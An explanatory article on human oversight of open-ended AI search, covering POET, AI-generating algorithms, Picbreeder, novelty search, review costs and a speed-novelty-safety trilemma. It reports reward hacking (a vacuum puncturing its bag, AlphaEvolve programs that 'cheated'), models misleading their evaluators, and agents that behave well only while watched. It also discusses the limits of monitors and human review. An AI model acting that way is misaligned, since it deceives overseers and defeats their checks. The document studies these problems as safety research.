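# Human oversight as a safeguard for open-ended AI systems

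## Open-ended search, AI-generating algorithms and training on human preferences

Open-ended search is an approach to building artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer process keeps producing new and varied results without a fixed final goal. The results, or artifacts, may be robot controllers, programs, proofs, designs, or new tasks for other programs to attempt. Some researchers see it as a route to AI that matches or outperforms people at most things, and a few think it is the fastest route. Such a process is hard to supervise because nobody has specified what it should ultimately produce. Several of its proponents therefore suggest human oversight, in which people watch, guide, correct or stop the system while it runs.

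### Searching without a fixed objective

In most machine learning, researchers choose a benchmark such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, decide how to score it, and adjust a program until the score stops rising. This works when small improvements lead towards the goal, but *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) explains that they often don't when the goal is very ambitious. Sometimes the score gives the search no guidance. IQ tests, for example, would be useless for breeding intelligence from bacteria, because it would be a very long time before any result was informative. Pursuing a higher score can also lead the search to a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse although far better solutions exist elsewhere. Rewarding engineers for heating food a little faster each year would not have produced the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar.

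For such goals, Clune prefers an algorithm that endlessly generates new challenges and solutions to them, as natural evolution does. Gazelles create a niche for cheetahs, and cheetahs create one for the microbes that live inside them. This process produced the human mind without having intelligence as a goal. Clune adds that a practical advantage of this approach is that nobody has to define or measure general intelligence, because we will know it when we see it. So even this approach relies on people to recognise the result.

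An early algorithm of this kind, novelty search, ignores the objective. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley designed it to compare each new candidate with an archive of earlier ones and favour those that behave most differently. It compares behaviour because countless settings of a robot's neural network make the robot fall over at once, and variety among those settings is useless. Clune gives the example of a simulated San Francisco in which robots earn credit for reaching places that no robot has reached before. Eventually they have to climb stairs, take lifts, open doors and pick locks. On problems with many local optima, Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search could succeed where a search aimed at the goal got stuck.

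But searching for novelty alone doesn't reward doing anything well. Quality-diversity search also rewards performance, by keeping the best artifact found in each of many categories. For example, if robot bodies are categorized by height and weight and measured by walking speed, the search returns the fastest tall, thin robot, the fastest short, heavy one, and so on. If a variant of one category's champion beats the champion of another category, it replaces that champion. Clune considers this goal switching essential to the method's success, because a design that has stopped improving in its own category may be useful in another.

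### POET, an algorithm that invents its own obstacle courses

Quality-diversity search in its original form works inside a single environment that people have built. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm, POET, that also generates the environments. The researchers tested POET on a simulated two-legged walker that has to cross an obstacle course. A small neural network controls the walker's four joints. The walker gains points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or straining its motors, and loses 100 for a fall. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230. The researchers chose this threshold after observing the scores that reasonably efficient walking earns.

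A run begins with one flat course and one untrained walker. POET then repeats a loop that, with changes of detail, turns up throughout the field:

1. It takes a course from its current collection, provided that the walker paired with that course already scores 200 or more.
2. It copies the course and varies it, for example with taller stumps, wider gaps or rougher ground. One round produces as many as 512 such copies.
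3. It tests the parent course's walker on each copy. Any copy on which the walker scores below 50 is too hard for now, and any above 300 is too easy; POET discards both.
4. It ranks the remaining copies by how much they differ from courses it has accepted before, and keeps the most novel. Once the collection is full, the oldest courses drop out to make room.

The collection serves as the archive, though it doesn't keep everything. Meanwhile, POET keeps training each walker on its own course. It scores many slightly altered versions of the walker's network and shifts the network towards the alterations that did well. It also regularly tests walkers on one another's courses. A walker that outscores a course's current walker, either immediately or after one step of training, replaces it.

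*POET* (Wang, Stanley and Clune, 2019), a plain-language account of the same work, gives an example of how much these transfers matter. On the flat course, the first walker learned to shuffle along without fully standing up, which earned 298 points. At iteration 400, POET made a copy of the course with stumps in it. The shuffling walker stumbled a lot there and scored 207, but over time it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it scored 311, and by iteration 2,300 further training had raised its score to 349. When the researchers blocked transfers and trained the shuffling walker only on flat ground for the whole period, it reached only 309. Training on the harder course had helped the walker learn a better way to cross the easier one, an order that few teachers would have planned.

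Wang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training could match POET. They took three hard courses POET had created and solved, each with a single type of obstacle, and trained new walkers on them directly, five times per course. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, against the 230 needed. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. Raising the difficulty step by step towards a POET course did not close the gap either. The comparison favours POET, since every test course was one it had already solved, and direct training performs competently on the easier course that people had designed for the same walker. Still, the results are good evidence that an indirect search can find solutions that direct training misses.

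POET can vary only the obstacles its designers specified, so it will never generate a door, a swimming pool or a game of chess. A follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), says the original still had difficulty balancing creativity against optimisation.

People make all their choices before POET runs, by specifying a list of obstacles and a few numerical settings. That is enough for a walker, because anyone can watch a video and see whether it is walking.

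### The three pillars of an AI-generating algorithm

Clune presents POET as a first step in a much larger plan. Clune says most researchers follow a "manual" path, in which they discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and trust that somebody will eventually combine dozens or hundreds of them. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would instead learn automatically how to produce general AI, meaning AI roughly as smart as people or smarter. The approach has three parts, which Clune calls pillars.

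The first is learned architectures. A neural network's architecture is the way its parts connect, and people have traditionally designed it by hand. Search programs can try out designs instead, and by 2019 they had found some that beat human designs on well-known image-recognition benchmarks.

The second pillar is learned learning algorithms, in which an outer process improves how a network learns, whereas ordinary training improves what it knows. One family of methods looks for starting settings that let a network learn any of a range of tasks quickly. Another trains a network to learn through its internal activity, with no further change to its settings. Clune compares the outer process to evolution, which slowly produced brains that learn fast.

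The third pillar, generating training environments, uses open-ended search. The algorithm has to produce the tasks, put them in a useful order and supply the reward that defines success in each. Clune calls this pillar the least studied and probably the hardest. Letting programs play against themselves is not a substitute because the game stays the same, and no amount of practice at Go will produce a program that can drive or write poetry.

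The case for AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs) rests largely on history. In computer vision, fully learned systems began to replace hand-built components around 2012, and Clune expects the same to happen to learning methods themselves. Evolution also shows that a simple algorithm can produce general intelligence, but it had a planet and billions of years to work with, which weakens the argument. Clune says it is an open question whether a practical amount of computing could achieve the same result. He thinks an AI-GA is more likely than the manual path to produce general AI first, but he is highly uncertain.

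Clune's plan has no settled answer to which environments the generator should treat as good, and this bears directly on oversight. POET's rule, that an environment should be neither too hard nor too easy and preferably new, is adequate for obstacle courses. But in a space that contains every possible task, a great many pointless tasks would also meet that rule, so something has to judge which tasks are worth having. Later researchers have turned to human judgement for this.

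The other is that useful artifacts need not make sense to people. Clune describes a network that generates images to train a second network to read handwritten digits. The images looked "completely unrecognizable and alien", but the second network learned to read real digits from them four times faster than from real examples. A person checking the images by eye would probably have thrown them out. Clune also expects the end product to be a complex machine whose inner workings its makers do not understand.

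### From research papers to a company

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, meaning that an observer keeps finding its artifacts both new and possible to learn from. They reason that outdoing people across a wide range of tasks requires solutions no person has yet found, and that a fixed set of human data cannot supply these indefinitely because an observer who has learned the data will eventually find nothing new in it. They conclude that the system must make its own discoveries, test them and build on what it learns.

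Tim Rocktäschel, who co-wrote that paper, has since co-founded Recursive Superintelligence with Clune and others to build such a system. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) put the company's value at $4.65 billion in May 2026, when it had fewer than 30 staff, and said it was betting on AI that improves itself "without human intervention". The launch announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, gives the means as "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". By July the company had agreed to spend $410 million on cloud computing. Amazon's press release, *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026), describes the working cycle: propose ideas, run experiments, validate the results, and use them to choose the next experiment. This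 cycle closely resembles POET's loop, with research ideas in place of obstacle courses.

In October the company released Flint, a free coding model small enough to run on a laptop. The company says the research system helped build nearly every part of it, although Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, also reports that a small team of people and AI agents built it together in under four months.

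In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune writes of losing sleep over the matter and grants that open-ended algorithms carry risks of their own, because they are creative and can surprise their makers. Clune works on them anyway because of the possible benefits, such as cures for disease, and because Clune believes somebody will build self-improving AI in any case, so people who care about safety should take part. The essay gives little argument for this inevitability, which is a convenient premise for someone founding a company. Clune's other reason, which is easier to test, is that open-ended search can itself find weaknesses in AI systems, for instance by inventing many different prompts that make a model misbehave. These tools are also automatic, and while they can find faults and perhaps help repair them, someone still has to decide what counts as a fault.

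### Training on human preferences

Hughes and colleagues suggest that people in the loop might drive an open-ended system. This resembles preference-based training, a widely used method in which developers train a system towards what people, or a model of their judgements, rate as better. Developers use it because many qualities are hard to express as a formula. Wang and colleagues could score a walker with points for distance and a penalty for falling, but nobody can write a similar formula for a helpful answer or a fair summary. Most people can, however, compare two summaries and say which they prefer.

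Developers start by having the system produce two or more outputs for the same request and asking a person to pick the best one. They repeat this many thousands of times. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It takes in an output and returns a number, and training adjusts it until the outputs that people preferred tend to get higher numbers. Finally, the developers train the original system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. They use the reward model in this last stage because it requires far more judgements than people have time to give. The best-known version of this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and chatbot developers rely on it heavily.

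In that last stage, the system is trained on a prediction of which outputs people would prefer, and that prediction depends on comparisons people have already made. When people cannot tell which of two outputs is better, their comparison provides little information about quality.

Unlike preference-based training, which pushes a system towards a high score, open-ended search has no final score to push towards. Hughes and colleagues give reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of learning from feedback collected beforehand, which they think falls short of open-endedness. The difference starts to blur once people steer the search by influencing which artifacts it produces next. A person who decides what goes into the archive is stating a preference, and a model that learns to make those decisions for them looks much like a reward model. Is human oversight of an open-ended system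 then a form of preference-based training, and does it fail at the same point, when the system makes things that people can no longer evaluate?

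## What the proposals say human oversight would do

Only a few papers suggest that people could keep an open-ended system safe, and most of them give the idea no more than a paragraph or two. Most were written by researchers who want such systems to exist, but the papers openly acknowledge that the designer has less control than usual. Some also list things people might do to regain some of that control.

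### Why the designer has less control

In the safety section of the paper that introduced AI-GAs, Clune's largest concern is that the approach is, by definition, an attempt to start a runaway process that leads to intelligence superior to our own. Someone might combine the right ingredients and set off an open-ended process with an amount of computing that had previously achieved very little. A researcher could start the experiment, go to sleep, and discover what had happened in the morning. In 2019 Clune thought this was unlikely soon and expected to see signs of progress first. But the researcher might recognise the key ingredients only afterwards, which is a problem for any plan that relies on somebody intervening at the right moment.

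Clune also thinks the resulting AI is less likely to share our values. A researcher who imitates natural evolution may make agents compete to survive, and in some simulated worlds the agents that deceive or attack others will do best. The researcher might not realise that the rules encourage this. If fierce competition turned out to be the quickest route to general AI, some organisations would have a reason to use it anyway. The search might also create agents that can suffer, as evolution did with animals. Inspecting the finished AI would not prevent that suffering, because it would already have happened.

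Clune is less sure how much it matters that people wouldn't understand how the resulting system works, since existing neural networks are already so hard to understand that it might make little difference if the new system were even harder.

Clune calls for more research, and says AI-GA researchers should talk constantly with safety researchers, take precautions, and ideally do safety work themselves. Clune gives people no task while the algorithm is running, whether selecting, steering or standing ready to stop it.

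Those tasks appear a year later in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020), which distinguishes between the ideal objective, explicit incentives and agent incentives. The ideal objective is what the designer actually wants, including that nobody gets hurt. Explicit incentives are whatever the algorithm rewards. Agent incentives are the goals that the resulting agents pursue, if those agents can learn for themselves. Suppose that the designer wants beneficial intelligence and imitates evolution to get it. The explicit incentive is then to survive and reproduce, and the agent incentives are drives such as hunger and sexual desire. Such drives can become harmful when conditions change. Hunger kept our ancestors fed, but in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does.

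In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive nearly always restates the objective. For example, a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is more like a guess about which pressures will eventually lead to something worth having. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to an organisation that funds research, or to the regulator of an economy, who doesn't choose the products even when regulating well.

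Ecoffet and colleagues think a gap between incentives and outcomes can be good. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet people went on to invent birth control, moral philosophy and much else that reproduction doesn't require. In their view, nearly everything of moral worth came from people outgrowing the incentive that made them. Much safety research tries to hold an AI to the goals its designers choose, so it may conflict with open-ended search, where outgrowing the original incentive can be desirable. The argument is appealing, but it rests on a single run of evolution, judged by the people it produced. They also accept that a highly intelligent agent might pursue a worthless goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, while fully understanding that it is worthless. A person watching a system depart from its incentives would have to work out whether the departure was good or bad.

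*Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) adds that an open-ended system keeps changing after people test it, so a test passed this month may reveal little about the agents the system produces next month. Parts that are harmless alone can also cause harm in combination. For example, several agents without harmful goals may end up in a competition where each has to harm the others to get by. Since an open-ended system must keep producing artifacts that are harder to predict than the earlier ones, nobody can review the whole run in advance.

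Unpredictable artifacts are not necessarily dangerous. POET can surprise its makers, but it can only generate obstacle courses. The argument is much stronger for a system that writes programs and can run them on the internet. Sheth and colleagues conclude that oversight of such systems has to happen during the run.

### Five functions for people

Ecoffet and colleagues call human input "one hope for making open-ended search safer". They suggest that people could select artifacts, change the incentives while the search runs, stop an agent before it causes harm, or breed the products of the search further. They also discuss the need for people to understand what the search has made. These five functions cover most of the roles later papers propose for people.

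Selecting means deciding which artifacts the search will build on. POET uses a rule about difficulty and novelty, but a person could choose instead. Sheth and colleagues suggest that people filter what passes into the next round. Hughes and colleagues more tentatively call putting humans in the loop "one possibility" for driving the search. They cite Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and OMNI, a paper on a model of interestingness. OMNI also remarks on safety.

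Ecoffet and colleagues cite experiments from 2014 in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley found that combining human selection with novelty search made the search more efficient. But an efficient search can still produce something harmful, and Ecoffet and colleagues leave human selection's effect on safety for future studies to test.

Changing what the search rewards should take much less of people's time than judging every artifact, because one adjustment can affect thousands of later results. But it is hard to know which adjustment to make. Hughes and colleagues note that open-ended systems often have no well-defined objective to modify and are increasingly unpredictable by design. They consider it an open problem to direct such a system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended. Without direction, a search through all of mathematics might produce only obscure theorems, and a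 search through all proteins might find only useless ones, so people would need to steer these systems even if safety were no concern.

Hughes and colleagues also want the system to bring unexpected and possibly important artifacts to the user's attention. This makes sense because people can't steer towards something they have never heard of. But it gives a lot of influence to whatever part of the system decides what people see. If that part picks ten artifacts out of a million to show a user, the user's choice among the ten is a fairly small part of the overall selection.

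Researchers could test whether changing incentives gives people any real control. Ecoffet and colleagues propose training a controller to choose the incentives for a search, given an exact description of the desired result. If even this controller couldn't get the result, a person with a vaguer idea of the goal would have little chance. They also suggest running a search for a while, copying it, and letting the copies continue with different random numbers. If the copies ended up very different, that would show that chance has a large influence on the outcome. Neither experiment would help a designer turn a vague wish into an exact description, a limitation Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge for the first experiment.

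The simplest function to describe is stopping an agent when a person sees it doing something dangerous. Sheth and colleagues also include this function. It works only if the person notices in time, and some harms have already happened by the time anyone notices. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore treat finding good artifacts without ever trying a catastrophic one as a separate problem. They suggest a modest test in which novelty search must discover as many robot behaviours as possible without ever running one that crashes the robot into a wall. A person with a stop button would usually learn that a behaviour was bad by watching the crash. A crash in simulation does no damage, which is one reason Sheth and colleagues recommend keeping systems in closed test environments while oversight methods improve.

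The fourth function, reshaping finished products, has the best supporting examples, though they come from animals. People bred wolves into dogs, and breeders tamed foxes in only 30 generations. Wolves and foxes did not evolve to be pets, yet people could adapt them. Ecoffet and colleagues contrast these successes with well-known failures. An attempt to increase honey production resulted in "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without reducing the problem they were meant to solve.

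The difference seems to be what people could see and undo. A fox breeder works with a contained population and can breed only the animals that are visibly tame. Nobody could recall the toads after their release. The examples therefore support reshaping an artifact before its release, if people can see the quality they care about. Honesty in a capable agent may be harder to see than tameness in a fox, since the agent could behave well only when somebody is testing it.

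Human oversight requires at least some understanding of the system being overseen. Ecoffet and colleagues note that the usual methods for interpreting neural networks take a lot of manual work and are suited to particular designs. A search that produces new designs could leave researchers in the position of neuroscientists, who have not managed to reverse-engineer the brain after decades of study. Ecoffet and colleagues would like tools that explain new designs automatically, but they describe the problem as slippery and hard to formalise.

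Hughes and colleagues go further and require that people at least partly understand the significance of new artifacts. People need this understanding to give informed direction, and a system they cannot learn from is no longer open-ended for them. Automated explanation is one way to meet the requirement, although a tool that could keep pace with an open-ended system would have to be able to explain anything. Another is to build systems that try to teach their observers as they run. Sheth and colleagues suggest having systems write out their reasoning in ordinary language, and examining the models' internal activity as a further check.

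| Function | Ecoffet and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | Sheth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting what the search builds on | Yes | "One possibility" | Yes |
| Changing incentives | Yes, during the run | Needed, but an open problem | Yes, through feedback and updated safety objectives |
| Stopping | Yes | No specific proposal | Yes |
| Reshaping finished products | Yes, by further breeding | No | No |
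| Understanding | Yes, with automated tools | Required | Yes, with written reasoning and study of internal activity |

### The cost of human attention

Ecoffet and colleagues warn that a search which depends on human input "can be intractably expensive". POET produces up to 512 new courses in a round, so a person who spent ten seconds on each could need about 85 minutes per round. Sheth and colleagues mention FunSearch, a system that evolves computer programs, which took roughly a million iterations to discover a useful new method for packing items into containers. Even at ten seconds per iteration, which is little time to review a program, checking them all would take more than a year of full-time work.

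To reduce the effort that human selection requires, Ecoffet and colleagues suggest finding out which kinds of human input have the most effect. They also ask whether a machine-learning model of human preferences could guide the search, citing a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and others that used such models successfully in reinforcement learning.

Sheth and colleagues call humans "a central component" of oversight, but say that human oversight is inherently limited by scale and by the difficulty of evaluating complex artifacts. More reviewers, or a model that imitates them, would help with scale but not much with an artifact that no reviewer can evaluate. Sheth and colleagues propose several additions, including lightweight automatic monitors that check everything and pass the worrying cases to more capable supervisors. They also suggest overseers that are themselves open-ended and evolve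 alongside the system. Such overseers might keep up better, but they would need oversight too.

The system could also change human judgement. Sheth and colleagues suggest that after long exposure to many machine-made artifacts, people might come to prefer what the system makes. Reviewers would then approve more and more of its output, which would look like improving alignment. The evidence for this is thin. Sheth and colleagues cite work in which language models learned to mislead their evaluators, but no experiment in which an open-ended system changed what people value.

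Sheth and colleagues say designers face a trilemma between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Speed is the rate at which the system makes new artifacts, novelty is how original those artifacts are, and safety means keeping within constraints and avoiding harmful outcomes.

Suppose a team can properly examine 100 artifacts a day and the system makes 1,000. The team could slow the system to 100 a day. It could keep the speed but allow only small variations on designs it has already checked, so that examining one in ten gives a fair idea of the rest. Or it could keep both speed and novelty, and release 900 unfamiliar artifacts a day that nobody has examined. Sheth and colleagues also propose capping how complex or novel each new artifact may be, which gives up some novelty so that reviewers can keep up.

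The word "necessarily" is too strong. Sheth and colleagues offer no proof, and their main real-world illustration is OpenClaw, an ecosystem of AI agents that grew rapidly while its security lagged behind. If the team found a way to check 1,000 artifacts a day just as carefully, it could have more safety at the same speed and novelty. The automatic monitors they recommend would be pointless if such improvements were impossible. The trilemma holds when a team's capacity to check artifacts is fixed, as it is for most teams on any given day.

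Their practical advice doesn't depend on the stronger claim. They want designers to decide openly how much of each quality to give up, because research projects otherwise tend to favour speed and novelty. They would allow more freedom for systems that make games or art, but in robotics or science, where a failure might be severe or irreversible, they would restrict exploration until oversight is good enough.

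### How much the authors claim

The proposals present human oversight as a research direction, and none claims that it is sufficient. Ecoffet and colleagues put their paragraph on human input among proposed benchmarks, and write that they have "few confident recommendations" for making open-ended search safe. They allow that it may be effectively hopeless to ensure that interventions in complex ecologies turn out well.

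Hughes and colleagues sound firmer because they list understanding and direction among the "minimum specifications" for a system worth building, but they don't say that anyone knows how to meet those specifications. They also warn that people and AI systems could together produce unforeseen problems even if every part were safe. They hope for safety measures that adapt to new failures and get stronger as a result, which assumes that the early failures are survivable.

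Sheth and colleagues say their proposals are not complete solutions. They consider the objection that attempts to constrain open-ended systems may fail or remove what makes them useful. They reply that they don't want broad restrictions, and that finding risks early can prevent both harmful failures and overregulation later. This is a reasonable answer to people who worry about slowing progress, but it does little to address the concern that the constraints won't work.

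The position had changed little by July 2026. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) concludes that any practical system able to extend its own methods of evaluation would need human oversight from the start, along with interpretability, outside validation and limits on self-modification. It treats designing these constraints as an open problem, as critical as building the capability.

Clune's essay of the same year, about working on self-improving AI despite the risks, makes a different case for safety. It relies on automatic fault-finding tools such as Rainbow Teaming and on a promise that Recursive will put safety first and expand its safety work "as needed", which leaves the company to decide what is needed. Clune cites the 2020 paper as an earlier warning about the risks, but doesn't mention the hope expressed in it that people could select, steer or stop what a search produces. A short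 personal essay is weak evidence of how a company supervises its systems, and Recursive may well have people doing all three.

In Amazon's press release, Recursive describes its AI as running experiments on how to "safely improve itself", so safety is one of the things the system researches. The Decoder reports that Recursive co-founder Tim Rocktäschel has spoken of an "information barrier", the writer Stanisław Lem's idea of a point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up. Recursive wants to break through this barrier. Rocktäschel also co-wrote, with Hughes, the paper that makes human understanding a minimum specification. Breaking through the barrier is compatible with human understanding if the company's systems help people keep up, but not if the systems carry on without people.

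## People choosing directly what the search builds on

Selection has been used the longest of the five functions. Since the 1980s, programmers have built evolutionary searches in which a person picks the parents, a method known as interactive evolution. Like preference-based training, it suits qualities that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula.

### Breeding pictures

The best-known example is Picbreeder, a website where people evolve pictures. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2008) presented the site as a way for people without artistic talent to take part in design. A visitor who starts from scratch sees 15 random pictures and picks between one and 14 of them. The program combines the features of the chosen pictures, adds small random changes and shows 15 new pictures, and the visitor picks again. Pictures that nobody picks have no descendants. When the visitor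 likes a result enough, they publish it on the site.

Each picture comes from a small neural network that takes a point's position and distance from the centre and returns a colour. The random changes apply to the network, so a single change can bend every line in the picture. Some changes add new parts to the network, which lets the pictures become more intricate over time.

People soon get tired of choosing. A typical session of interactive evolution lasts 10 to 20 generations, according to a 2001 review by Takagi, and that is rarely long enough to produce anything remarkable. Picbreeder gets around the problem by letting anyone continue evolving a published picture. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) report that in the site's first three years, visitors made more than 155,000 selections and published more than 7,500 pictures. The average published picture came from a session of about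 20 generations, but it had about 151 generations behind it, including the earlier sessions it built on. Fewer than 2% of the 763 top-rated pictures had taken 20 generations or fewer.

Sharing the work among many people doesn't guarantee that enough of them will do it. Most of the site's visitors only looked around, and ten users published more than half of the top-rated pictures. In *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*, Lehman and Miikkulainen tried paying people for their choices instead, which avoids the problem of boredom but costs money.

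How a system combines people's choices also matters. An earlier website, the Living Image Project, collected 300 votes before each new generation and had reached generation 25 after 14 months. Picbreeder is much faster because one person's choice is enough to continue a line. This works well for pictures, since nobody has to look at the ones they dislike. But it would be a poor rule for anything dangerous, because one careless or malicious person could continue a line of harmful programs even if a thousand others had declined to.

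Selectors also can't see where a line is heading. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces a picture of a car back through a frog and an eye to a face. Nobody who kept the face was trying to make a car. Secretan and colleagues likewise found that most top-rated pictures had parents that were not top-rated themselves. In an earlier experiment, Woolley and Stanley set finished Picbreeder pictures as targets for an automatic search, and the same evolutionary algorithm that had produced the pictures could not find them again. People had apparently been good at keeping pictures that later proved useful, though they could not have explained why at the time. So approving every parent in a line does not mean approving what the line eventually produces.

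### Human selection with novelty search

Woolley and Stanley (2014), in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, tested whether novelty search could take over the tedious part of interactive evolution. The task in each of two mazes was to evolve a neural network that drives a simulated robot to the goal. The robot senses only nearby walls and the general direction of the goal. Both mazes have dead ends close to the goal, so a search that rewards closeness tends to get stuck in them.

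The user sees the paths of 12 robots on a map of the maze, selects the promising ones, and chooses what the computer should do with them. It can breed a single new generation, run novelty search in the background until it has 12 robots that behave in new ways, or try to improve the selected robots by rewarding closeness to the goal. Six people other than Woolley and Stanley, all of whom already knew about evolutionary algorithms, each solved every maze five times. The researchers compared these 30 runs per maze with 30 runs of each of four other methods.

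| Method | Candidates tested, medium maze | Candidates tested, hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| People with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| People without novelty search | 12,741 | 24,447 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Automatic search, rewarded for following the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Automatic search, rewarded for closeness to the goal | 55,066 | Only 4 of 30 runs succeeded |

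People working with novelty search needed less than a third as many candidates as novelty search alone. They also finished sooner, taking under seven minutes on the hard maze, even though the computer had to wait for them. They made 32 choices on that maze, compared with about 1,180 for people working without novelty search. These figures are averages, and individual runs varied a lot.

Users could see the way out of the maze, which might explain their success. To test this, Woolley and Stanley included the automatic search that earned rewards for following the correct route. It did no better than novelty search on the medium maze and only somewhat better on the hard one. They suggest that people also notice subtler things that would be hard to express in a formula, such as a robot doubling back before rejoining the right path. The two human conditions are harder to compare because users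 without novelty search also had to work with larger random changes at each breeding step, which may account for some of the difference in results.

The experiment is good evidence that a little human judgement can make a search much more efficient, at least when people can judge a candidate by glancing at a line on a map. It did not test safety, because no behaviour counted as harmful and the worst thing a robot could do was get stuck.

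The efficiency also came partly from showing people fewer candidates. With 12 robots on the screen, a person making 32 choices sees fewer than 400 of the 7,481 candidates, or about 5%. The computer ran the rest without anyone watching, and during the background searches it chose parents from among them by itself. That is fine for a simulated maze, but in a search that could produce something harmful, people would not see most of the opportunities for harm.

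One benchmark that Ecoffet and colleagues propose could be adapted to test whether human selection makes a search safer as well as faster. In the benchmark, a quality-diversity search receives a list of categories in which it should find excellent artifacts and another list in which it should never find any. The researcher must decide which categories get to reproduce so that the search fills the first list and avoids the second. The adapted test would put a person in charge of those decisions and compare the results with those of an automatic rule.

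### Reviewing a million candidates

Woolley and Stanley's users needed about a second per path, including the time the computer took. Programs are much harder to judge. At ten seconds each, judging the million FunSearch iterations that Sheth and colleagues mention would take about 2,800 hours, or 1.4 working years.

Even ten seconds per program is optimistic. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets an expert watch and steer a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs. In the longest demonstration, a co-author used it for about 16 hours over seven days, while the search produced just over 200 programs. This comes to nearly five minutes per program, though the expert examined only some of them closely and had an AI assistant to explain the code. At that rate, a million programs would take about 40 years of full-time work.

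Reviewers of a large search therefore have to take a sample. Suppose they look at a random 1%, which is 10,000 candidates, or 28 hours of work at ten seconds each. They have a 99% chance of missing any particular harmful artifact, so if there are k of them, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.99^k. This is 1% for one harmful artifact, about 10% for ten, 63% for a hundred, and 95% for about 300.

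These figures assume that reviewers recognise every harmful artifact they see. If they recognise only half, their chance of catching at least one of a hundred harmful artifacts drops from 63% to 39%. Catching one would be a useful warning, but the other 99 would probably remain.

The rule for choosing parents determines what happens to artifacts that nobody looks at. In Picbreeder, a picture becomes a parent only if somebody picks it, so a picture that people overlook has no descendants. In EvoMaestro, the search chooses parents automatically, generally favouring high scores, and the expert can step in to combine two programs, suggest a change to one, or ban one from becoming a parent again. A program that nobody has looked at can therefore become a parent, and its offspring may inherit any flaws it has. The same is true of any search that continues while people review a random sample.

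Reviewers could use their 28 hours better by reviewing only the candidates that the search picks as parents. If the search picks one candidate in a hundred, this takes no more labour than the random sample and gives much more control, because no candidate would have offspring without someone's approval. But the search would have to wait for a person at every generation, as in the Living Image Project. Each candidate would also normally still run once before anybody saw it, because the search uses its score to pick parents.

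Another option is to direct people's attention to the candidates that matter most. By default, EvoMaestro flags programs that score at least 15% better than their parents. This is a sensible way to find good algorithms, but a harmful program with an ordinary score would not be flagged. Experts can replace the rule with their own, which helps if they know what they are looking for. In a study by Liang and colleagues, 12 participants understood a search better with EvoMaestro than with an existing interface and found the work less taxing. The researchers did not test whether people produced better or safer programs with it.

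### Visible behaviour and hidden motives

But if people could look at everything and choose every parent, their choices would be the explicit incentive of the search, in Ecoffet and colleagues' terms, because an artifact would reproduce by being the kind of thing people pick. This has an advantage over a fixed formula. The designer's ideal objective includes many things that nobody thought to write down, and a person who sees one of them going wrong can stop picking the artifacts responsible.

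However, the person can respond only to what they see. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns rewards for collecting dirt and learns to puncture its own bag so that it can keep collecting the same dirt. A person watching it would probably notice the mess and pick a different robot. But if the video showed only the patch of floor in front of the robot, that robot might look like the best cleaner.

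Something similar happens with real programs. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians for three months as they used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs. A single run can produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long. The mathematicians mostly judged the programs by their scores and by pictures of the mathematical objects the programs constructed. One user found that the system had invented a new kind of list and redefined "length" for it. Another said that often, when the system seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating." The mathematicians caught these cheats, and some later published new results, but they had to keep checking and rewriting the scoring rules.

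The incentives an agent has learned are harder to see than a cheat in its code. Two household robots might both clean the floor properly whenever someone is watching, one because it has learned to value a clean floor and the other because it has learned to value being picked. A person choosing between them has no reason to prefer either, so the search will build on both. The difference will matter once nobody is watching, or once the second robot finds an easier way to get picked.

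Picbreeder offers unusually clear evidence that networks that behave identically can work very differently inside. Researchers took a Picbreeder network that draws a skull and used gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, to make another network draw the same picture. Nobody could have told the two apart from their original pictures, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the internal workings of Picbreeder networks as radically different from those of networks trained this way. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a web page by Earle and colleagues, shows what happens to the skulls when someone adjusts one connection at a time. In the network that people bred, one connection opens the skull's mouth and another makes it wink, while the same kind of adjustment wrecks the skull in the trained copy.

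The example also shows that selection can affect a network's internal structure, even though nobody looks at it. According to *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Picbreeder favours networks in which small changes produce varied and meaningful pictures, because people find those pictures compelling. If the first change to a network ruined its picture, people would have nothing to pick in the next generation. Over many generations, people therefore also select for how a lineage tends to vary.

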